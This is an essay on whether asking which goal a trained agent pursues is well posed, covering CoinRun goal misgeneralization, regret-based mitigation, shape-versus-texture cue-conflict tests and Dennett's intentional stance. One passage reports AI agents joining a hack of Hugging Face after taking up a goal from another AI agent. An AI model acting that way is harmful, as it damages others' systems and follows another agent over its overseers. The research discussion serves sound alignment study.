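# Whether asking which single goal an agent pursues is well posed

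## What a goal test asks and what it takes for granted

Engineers who train an artificial agent, a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, usually want it to bring about a particular result. They reward that result in training and check that the agent achieves it. But in training the result often occurs together with something else, and an agent that pursued the other thing would have scored just as well. To find out which of the two a trained agent pursues, researchers build situations in which they no longer occur together and watch what the agent does. The question "which goal does it pursue?" has a definite answer only if several things are true of the agent.

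### The CoinRun experiment

Karl Cobbe and colleagues designed the video game CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of how well agents trained by reward play levels they have never seen. In CoinRun a character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps, and only the coin earns reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a huge variety of them and cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of key presses.

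Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. Then they tested it on levels where the coin lay at a random but reachable spot. The agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to bump into the coin on the way.

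Some terms are needed to state the result exactly. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed; here a neural network computes it from the picture on the screen. The reward function scores steps during training: a fixed positive amount for the step on which the character takes the coin, and nothing for any other. A utility function scores outcomes, and researchers use one to describe what an agent seems to want. A utility function that gives 1 to outcomes in which the character stands at the right-hand end, and 0 to the rest, describes the CoinRun agent's test behaviour rather well, although nobody put such a function into the training. "Take the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are candidate goals, since each explains the behaviour in training equally well. Moving the coin turns the game into a decorrelation test: it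 puts the agent in situations where candidate goals that coincided in training call for different actions. (Vision researchers do something similar with pictures that have the shape of one animal and the texture of another.)

An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. Koch and colleagues first called this an "objective robustness failure", then adopted the newer name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) for the 2022 edition of their paper. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact definition in terms of the intended reward function, R, and another reward function, R′. On the training levels, the agent's policy is close to both the best policy for R and the best policy for R′. On the test levels, it is still close to the best policy for R′ but no longer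 close to the best policy for R.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Otherwise, an agent that simply could no longer act competently would count as pursuing a new goal. In their example from a different game, an agent got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped its view upside down, and nobody would describe that as pursuing a new goal.

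Koch and colleagues say the CoinRun agent frequently missed the coin, but they show the rate only in a chart and give no number in the text. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training and ran the agent on 50,000 test levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them and missed it in about 41%. A comparison program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down got the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Two of them work for Aligned AI, a company whose proprietary training method they promote in the paper, but the figures for the ordinary agent do not depend on that method. They scored the agent differently from Koch and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

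*Goal Misgeneralization* replicated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and added a neater check. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in the test, and the agent's average reward hardly changed, so any coins it collected were collected by accident. Their web page *coinrun videos* shows randomly selected recordings in which the agent runs to the end of the level and time runs out with zero reward.

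The preference for the end of the level was easy to change. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels, and the agents ran past the coin less often as that share rose. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end. When training coins could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level. Koch and colleagues conjecture that without such levels agents learn to head for the end because "move as far right as possible" is such a simple rule. They grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when coin and end were indistinguishable in training, but they reply that more realistic training environments will probably contain such coincidences too.

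### How rare can the telling levels be?

Later work has mostly focused on prevention. Armstrong and colleagues used a method that proposed two reward functions fitting the training data, let a human pick the right one, and raised the share of coins collected to 71.70%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (July 2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied what happens when training includes levels that distinguish the candidate goals, but only very rarely. They call the unintended candidate a proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal is not best for the true one.

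Ordinary training optimizes for the highest average return, where return is the total reward collected, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up 1% of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on the other 99% and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Real training always stops a little short of the best, and if it stops 0.01 short, it can end on the proxy-pursuing policy. This is the paper's first theorem, which shows that misgeneralization can happen but not that it is likely.

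The remedy is to train the agent on levels where its regret is high. Regret is the gap between a policy's return on a level and the highest return any policy could get there. An adversarial algorithm keeps choosing these levels. An agent that neglects the true goal has high regret on exactly the distinguishing levels, so the adversary supplies more of them. The second theorem shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its return on every mixture of the available levels is within the same margin of the best possible. This guarantee assumes that the agent can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward signal is correct on them.

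In experiments on three small grid mazes, ordinary training kept producing proxy-pursuing agents until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun does not apply generally. An appendix to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that the low-scoring agents still collected plenty of proxy reward, so incompetence was not the main cause of their low scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the regret-based methods generally more robust. The strongest version, which had access to the exact maximum return for each level, avoided producing proxy-pursuing agents in all three mazes even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. With an estimated maximum, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze, where the agent has to collect keys and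 open chests.

### Four assumptions

This kind of prevention requires a clear idea of the right goal and a way to tell when the agent isn't pursuing it, but not a full account of what the agent pursues instead. A researcher who runs a decorrelation test and then names the agent's goal is making a stronger claim, and a standard from mathematics helps show how much stronger.

The standard goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard in the early twentieth century. A problem is well posed if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if the solution changes little when the data change little. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar from its present temperatures meets all three conditions. Working out the bar's temperatures an hour ago from its present ones fails the third, because heat evens out differences as it spreads. Two very different pasts can therefore lead to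 present temperatures too similar to distinguish by measurement.

Inferring a goal from behaviour also means working backwards, from what an agent did to what would explain it. Hadamard's three conditions become the assumptions that the agent has a goal (existence), has only one (uniqueness), and keeps the same one from one situation to the next (stability). Stability is a slightly loose fit, since Hadamard had small changes in mind and moving a coin across a whole level is not obviously small. The test is also multiple choice. Researchers draw up candidate goals and see which one the behaviour fits, which assumes that the agent's goal is among the candidates.

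The first assumption is that the agent has a goal at all. A CoinRun level could have a wall that the character can clear only by going back to the left and climbing a higher platform. An agent that pursued the end of the level, and had the skill, would make the detour. An agent that had learned only links from pictures to key presses, such as jumping when an obstacle is near and otherwise pressing right, would keep running at the wall. On ordinary test levels the two would behave much the same, so their scores would reveal little about whether either had a goal. In the comparison by Armstrong and colleagues, a random rightward program that no one would say had a goal finished within four percentage points of the trained agent. Koch and colleagues credit a system with a goal only where doing so helps to predict its behaviour, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. That standard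 excludes an agent that acts at random, but it is less clear whether it excludes one that has only learned links.

Uniqueness could fail even in a single unchanged level, because policies can be random. Suppose researchers replay the level a hundred times, and the agent turns back for the coin in sixty runs and passes it by in forty. "Mostly the coin" would fairly summarize the counts, but it would not settle whether the agent has one goal and pursues it unreliably, or acts on one of two goals, each with some probability.

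Several goal descriptions can fit an agent's behaviour even when the agent has one definite goal, which is a different problem from the agent having more than one. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with an agent's behaviour in a setting whenever the agent performs the corresponding task well there, and they note that several goals may meet this standard at once. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Koch and colleagues repeat a distinction from that field between two kinds of reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Some differ only in scale, and there is no need to tell them apart because doubling every reward changes no choice. Others agree on every situation observed so far but would favour different actions elsewhere, and decorrelation tests are designed to separate these. If an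 agent really does act on two goals, it will keep giving mixed results no matter how good the test is.

Suppose an agent fetches every coin that lies in the last fifth of a level and runs past all the others. The test result then depends on where the testers put the coin, and two laboratories could report opposite goals for the same network, each with sound statistics. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar in one of their mazes. They kept the walls and the starting point fixed, moved the cheese that served as the true goal over 122 levels, and found agents that did well with the cheese in some positions and badly with it in others. Shah and colleagues always define a goal relative to a setting, so they write in *Goal Misgeneralization* that "there is no unique revealed objective".

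The list of candidate goals has been tested in an actual experiment. In the 2022 edition of their paper, Koch and colleagues let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. Until then, "reach the end" and "move right" had called for the same actions, wherever the coin was. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The original choice between the coin and the end had therefore selected an option that combined two candidate goals.

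The network that Koch and colleagues trained had two outputs, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to it. The goal therefore appears to be the coin judging by the reward function, the wall judging by the critic, and a direction of travel judging by the actor.

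## Forced choice between two cues in tests of image classifiers

Vision researchers met a simpler version of this problem before anyone moved the coin in CoinRun. It was simpler because an image classifier only labels pictures, so nobody has to settle whether it has a goal. A cat in a photograph usually has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a network that relied on either would label it correctly. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two kinds of cue with a cue-conflict test, which uses pictures in which two cues point to different labels.

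### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bottle and truck. They gathered 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was typically a patch of its skin or fur. For man-made objects, they used pictures of many objects of the same kind, such as a picture full of bottles. They then used style transfer to combine an object picture with a texture picture, keeping the object's contours but applying the texture's surface patterns across the whole image, which could produce a cat with elephant skin.

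They made five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and the texture came from the same category.

Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs, then the standard design for image recognition) labelled the pictures. All four had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and Geirhos and colleagues translated their answers into the 16 categories. Ten people also saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is a ratio:

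shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

A network can give any of sixteen answers for the picture of the cat with elephant skin, but the score counts only "cat" and "elephant". If the network answers "bottle", the picture adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so it doesn't affect the score.

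### Answers that match neither cue

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two networks with the same shape bias, 0.8, although one of them can hardly recognise anything in the pictures. That network labels 8% of the pictures by shape and 2% by texture, so its score is 8 ÷ 10. The other labels 80% by shape and 20% by texture, so its score is 80 ÷ 100. On 1,200 pictures, the first score would be based on 120 answers, with the other 1,080 discarded, and the second on all 1,200.

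Restricting answers to a short list of labels adds another distortion. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. If the list contains only cat and dog, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues tested a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs and found that, on average, 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture when all labels were allowed, so three-quarters matched neither. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias (the share of shape matches among answers that match either cue) is 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list. Individual networks can change less. In the paper's appendix, ResNet-50's shape bias rises from just under 20% to 22%.

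People also have trouble identifying both cues in these pictures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to name the shape and the texture in each one. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the volunteers agreed with each other at 0.73 about shapes and 0.29 about textures. The very high human shape bias may therefore arise partly because people can't make out the texture.

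Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows each cue in a separate picture. Shape pictures contain only white contours on black, for classes with a distinctive form such as the hourglass. Texture pictures contain rearranged patches from the inside of an object, for classes with a distinctive surface such as the strawberry. For each picture, they find where the correct label comes in the network's ranking of all labels and take the reciprocal, so first place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Every answer therefore counts, and a near miss scores higher than an answer that ranks the correct label far down. The average over the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity, and they compute texture sensitivity in the same way. They still compute a texture preference, by dividing texture sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities. For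 ResNet-50 it is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures.

Their tables contain a real case of a score that rises for the wrong reason. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer despite tiny changes to a picture that are designed to mislead it. A ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict pictures, against 22% for the ordinary version. Yet it was worse at recognising shapes, with a shape sensitivity of 0.43 against 0.56.

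It is doubtful, though, that the replacement measures preference, because none of its pictures contains both cues and the network never has to choose between them. A network could recognise outlines and surfaces equally well and still classify by surface whenever the two conflicted. The results also depend on a careful choice of classes. Kim and colleagues tried four kinds of training that they expected to promote shape. All four produced a statistically significant shift towards shape with the classes they chose, but none did with less distinctive classes.

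### Changing the pictures and keeping the network

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that the original pictures gave texture an unfair advantage. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it. They used the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 throughout, without modifying it. They masked each picture, erasing everything outside the object, and then shrank the masked object. Shrinking should favour shape, because halving an object's height and width halves the length of its contours but reduces its area to a quarter.

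The table gives the measured shape bias. The other columns are percentages of all pictures, calculated from the shape bias and the share of answers that matched either cue.

| Pictures | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Masked | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Masked, resized to 50% | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| Masked, resized to 25% | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

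Masking alone took the network from a clear texture bias to a clear shape bias, and the share of answers matching neither cue did not change. This is good evidence that the background caused much of the texture bias. The later steps are harder to interpret because more and more answers matched neither cue. In the last step, the shape bias rose slightly even though the network gave far fewer shape answers, because texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

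Wolff and Wolff also trained smaller networks on artificial pictures, each of which combined two of ten features: coloured circles, plain shapes and simple patterns. They then tested the networks on pictures that combined features from different classes. The networks tended to classify by whichever feature filled more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preferences reversed, and they found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture as such. So a shape bias of 21% describes a network on a particular set of pictures, and the same network can have a very different bias on another set.

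### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, abandoned conflicting cues. Like Wolff and Wolff, they object to the texture in the background. They add that the texture cue also carries colour and pieces of contour, and that people responded by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

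Their alternative is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy the network loses. To weaken texture, they smooth the surfaces with a filter that mostly spares the edges. To weaken shape, they cut the picture into squares and shuffle them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape). An answer that matches neither cue now counts as an error.

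An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture weakened and 83% with global shape broken up, but only 28% with local shape broken up. People kept 98%, 97% and 76% respectively. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% with local shape broken up, so the weakness does not come from the network's design alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The pattern also varied with subject matter, with networks trained on aerial and satellite images relying more on texture and those trained on medical images more on colour.

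The comparison between cues is the weak point, because cutting a photograph into 36 squares and shuffling them may not be as severe as smoothing its surfaces, or may be more so. A network might lose more accuracy from the shuffling because it relies on local shape, or because shuffling destroys more of the information anyone would need to recognise the object. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling can introduce artefacts such as visible blocks.

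Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure damage to shape and damage to texture on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the ratio of the distance between the 16 categories to the spread within them. The damage is 1 − J(after) ÷ J(before), so 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before. They then compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at settings that did similar damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture after all.

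This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but it does not settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffling with warping as well as matching the damage. What counts as equal damage also depends on the measurements they chose. Still, their objection is sound, because the cues need to be comparable even when they are removed one at a time to avoid a forced choice.

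### In defence of the original test

Jiang and colleagues distinguish cue preference, which cue determines the answer when the two disagree, from feature reliance, how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Much of the dispute comes from treating a measurement of one as a measurement of the other. Measuring cue preference requires pictures in which the cues disagree, and Geirhos and colleagues used such pictures with some care. They kept only source pictures that all four networks labelled correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined picture cannot come from an object or texture that the network never recognised. The shape bias ratio discards answers that match neither cue, but they plotted the share of answers matching either cue beside each ratio, so readers could see how many were discarded. They also noted that many pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

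In control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the textures, and the answers hardly changed. Ten more were told to ignore the shapes but still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers took this as a sign that people find it very hard to disregard shape. Given how badly Kim's volunteers did on the textures, people may also have been unable to make them out. When the conflict pictures were instead made by filling an object's silhouette with a texture, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced, though the results broadly agreed with the main experiment.

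The best evidence in favour of the test comes from retraining. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures was 81%, against 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary photographs. Both networks saw the same test pictures, so the difference must lie in the networks. The training and test pictures were made with different style-transfer methods, so that the result would not depend on a single method. A network's measured shape bias depends heavily on the pictures, as Wolff and Wolff showed, but comparing two networks on the same pictures can still be informative if the share of discarded answers is also reported.

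### From classifiers to agents

A decorrelation test for an agent can go wrong in the same ways. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It generally chose the gem, apparently favouring colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this behaviour in more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze.

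Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the two objects had not been equally visible. The maze was shrunk from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent saw it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. With redrawn objects, most agents still preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these preferences have little to do with shape. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that learned to look for green would go to the green line, while one that learned to look for red would go to the yellow gem. The random seed of the training run could be enough to determine which channel an agent used. If they are right, most of the agents are best described as looking for a particular colour channel, an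 option that the choice between "colour" and "shape" left out.

Some runs fit neither candidate goal because the agent gets stuck, runs out of time or, in CoinRun, dies on the way. A score built like the shape bias would drop all of these runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead plotted each agent's preference against the average length of its runs, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. The run lengths showed that several agents with no preference between the gem and the red line could still navigate well. A 50% score alone would not have distinguished them from agents that could no longer navigate.

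A run can fit a candidate goal by accident. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with one visible object and one invisible one, it stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of runs because that object lay on its route. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference. Even a full preference is only relative. An agent that always takes the gem first might ignore the line when the line is alone in the maze, or might go to it just as reliably.

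A forced choice is also harder to interpret for an agent than for a classifier. A classifier gives one answer per picture, while an agent acts many times in a run, and each action changes what it observes next. It can set off towards the gem and turn to the line when the line comes close, take a middle route that keeps both within reach, or, if the rules allow, collect one and then the other. In the simplified maze, picking up either object ended the run, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded which one it was. An agent that went straight to the line would get the same entry as one that first headed for the gem and then turned to the line. Likewise, in CoinRun, an agent that ran to the end of the level and then came back for the coin would count as having taken the coin.

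## The intentional stance, on which a goal is a pattern in behaviour

An agent that heads for the gem and then turns to the line may have wanted the gem and changed its mind, or wanted the line all along and taken a poor route. It may also have wanted nothing and moved towards whatever colour filled most of its view. Choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what it means to have a goal. Koch and colleagues took theirs from Dennett, who holds that a goal is a pattern in a system's behaviour.

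### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting what an object will do. On the physical stance, the predictor applies the laws of physics to what the object is made of, as a cook does roughly when judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner. On the design stance, the predictor ignores the material and assumes that the object will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when something stops the object from working as designed, so predicting what a clock pumped full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

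Someone taking the intentional stance predicts an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. They work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then expect it to act on those beliefs to further those wants. By default, they assume the agent has true beliefs about anything important to it that it has had a chance to learn about. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. The method works on people almost all the time, and Dennett also applies it to mammals, clams, chess computers and, with less conviction, lightning.

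Assuming that a chess computer wants to win makes its moves easier to predict. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good. Someone who makes this assumption can ignore the rest without knowing anything about the computer's circuits or program.

But the intentional stance is justified only where it gives predictions that the observer did not already have and could not easily get in another way. Dennett points out that his lectern could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but observers already knew it would and chose the belief and desire to match. "It wants to reach the end of the level" meets the standard for the CoinRun agent, at least on levels like the ones in the test, because a person who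 had never watched the agent play could have used that sentence to predict that it would run past a coin.

Dennett holds that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it then works is "perfectly objective". This view still seems to make goals depend on how much the observer knows. Dennett considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement on Wall Street, particle by particle, without ever mentioning a belief or a desire. Dennett replies that a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have moved his fingers and vocal cords in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Martians who calculated each movement separately would not see what all of those ways have in common.

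### When two interpretations do equally well

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness to make the idea of a pattern more exact. A picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, sending a rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer bits. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. As the stray dots multiply, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule no longer saves any bits.

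Two observers can differ in how many exceptions they accept to keep a rule simple. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder on each prediction. Both do better than chance and get rich by betting.

Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of what she believes and wants mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Brown may be right that she will, while Jones may be right on other occasions, such as about what she would order for dinner. Each can attribute his wrong predictions to noise. If neither can find anything in his errors that would help him improve his account, Dennett holds that no deeper fact need settle which account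 gives Ella's real beliefs and desires. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett's case is different because Brown and Jones make conflicting predictions about what Ella will do, while the two scales only express the same temperature in different units.

Some interpretations are still better than others. An interpretation fails when only increasingly far-fetched additions can save it. For example, someone might defend the claim that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded by adding that she took the bullets for chocolates in foil. Dennett also thinks that radically different interpretations of equal merit hardly ever arise for people in practice, and his reason bears on artificial agents. A thermostat has a state that an observer might call the belief that the room is too cold. The same mechanism could control the water in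 a tank or the speed of a train, so the state could just as well be a belief about water or speed. If engineers gave the thermostat an eye, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuels to buy, fewer and fewer interpretations would fit, until in practice only one was left.

The CoinRun agent is much closer to the thermostat than to Ella. A decorrelation test rules out some readings of its behaviour, but it doesn't add to what the agent has learned. If the network has learned very little about coins, walls and the ends of levels, several readings may fit its behaviour in every test anyone can devise.

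### Language models as intentional systems

People already take the intentional stance toward agents built on language models. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety* that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking the website Hugging Face. Levine describes them as having adopted a goal that came from another AI agent, not a human. We can predict far more about their next steps from that description than from a list of their network weights.

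Dennett describes interpretationism as the view that whether someone has a particular belief is a matter of interpretation, like whether someone has style. The opposite view treats a belief like a virus, which is either in the body or not. Dennett draws on both, since he thinks belief is objective but visible only to someone who uses the predictive strategy. On his view, the question of a language model's goals depends on whether attributing beliefs and desires to the model predicts what it does, regardless of whether it is conscious or built anything like a brain.

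Critics can reply that the model only behaves as if it had goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recounts an earlier dispute about much simpler machines, in which some writers counted thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insisted that these merely resemble agents in some ways. The paper proposes studying "as-if" agency in all these systems, even if the sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important. As-if agency is enough for a decorrelation test, which also aims to predict behaviour.

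### Agents and devices

Deciding whether a goal really helps with prediction calls for something to compare it with. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with a description that mentions no goal. A "device" follows a rule that links what it observes to what it does. An "agent" has a goal and mostly takes the best action for it. Given a record of what a system did, they calculate how probable each kind of description makes those actions. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

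P(agent, given the actions) = P(actions, if agent) ÷ [P(actions, if agent) + P(actions, if device)]

A thermostat is a borderline case of having a goal, because its mechanism, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple to describe as its goal, "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is a much clearer case. It can play at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. Describing its mechanism takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a network that only maps pictures to key presses, like the one in CoinRun, can still count as having a goal.

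Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on an object that they steered around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. With four possible moves for each of the 24 combinations, there are about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent's goal was one of the four balloons, and it sometimes took a wrong step. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the recorded moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

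| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning at every wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the difference of nearly 7 means the agent description made the moves more than 900 times as probable as the alternative did. Even the roundabout trip to the blue balloon counted as goal-seeking, because it would be hard to get there at all by reacting to one cell at a time.

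Two of the other results are less convincing than they look. Orseau and colleagues remark that an observer might be tempted to say that the object that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, and that this temptation fades once a simple rule covers its moves. But the only goals in the calculation were the four balloons, so "avoid walls" was never tested. For the random moves, the device description received a probability of 92%, although it predicted them worse than giving each of the four moves an equal chance at every step, which would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6. The formula does not allow for the possibility that neither description fits, much as the shape bias ratio leaves out answers that match neither cue.

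In another example, the object headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Orseau and colleagues scored these moves under two assumptions about agents. When an agent had to keep one goal throughout, it scored 92.1, worse than the device's 64.5, so the object apparently had no goal. When an agent could switch goals, with a chance of 1 in t + 1 at step t, it scored 30.3, and the object had two goals in succession. The same moves therefore show either no goal or two, depending on whether the observer allows an agent to switch goals. For part of the route, the calculation also ruled out the magenta balloon but left open which of the other three the object was after, so it can be clear whether a system has a goal before it is clear which goal it has.

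*Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that this definition works poorly in simple settings with only a few possible behaviours, where a rule can be as short as a goal, as with the thermostat. It proposes instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues make a weaker claim, because they present their probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge.

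### A score for a stated goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the device and compare each goal with uniform guessing. The observer starts by choosing a utility function. For every level of success that is possible, the observer finds the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. These policies range from clumsy to expert and assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. The observer then picks the one that best predicts the agent's actual choices and calculates how much better it does than guessing:

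score = average of [ln P(action the agent took) − ln(1 ÷ number of available actions)], for the best-predicting policy

When the agent makes a single choice, each of these policies selects an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action). At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β increases, the policy takes the best action more reliably, and when β is negative, it tends to take the worst.

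In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally often to its left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor gives each move a probability of 1, and ln 1 = 0. Guessing gives each move a probability of ½, and ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor has β = ln 2, which gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, so the score is 0.19 nats, just over a quarter of the score for the mouse that always goes to the cheese.

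Suppose the cheese always lies on a yellow mat. A utility function that gives +1 for reaching the mat assigns every move the same expected utility as the function for the cheese, so it leads to the same predicting policies and the same scores, 0.69 for one mouse and 0.19 for the other. A high score for the cheese shows that the goals that coincide with it predict the mouse's behaviour well, but it cannot show that the mouse has only one of them, or which one.

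If testers always put the mat on the opposite side from the cheese, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese and also 0.69 for the mat, because it always avoids the mat and a negative β predicts that. MacDermott and colleagues note that avoiding an outcome scores as high as seeking it, and they suggest adding a minus sign to the score when an agent does worse than chance. Testers could also place the cheese and the mat independently, so that the mouse ends up at the mat half the time and the mat scores 0.

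No placement will separate an end from a means that always leads to it. A theorem in the paper shows that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one, provided the observer picks the best utility function for each. For example, an agent that works towards next week's result, and can affect it only through tomorrow's, will also look as if it wants tomorrow's.

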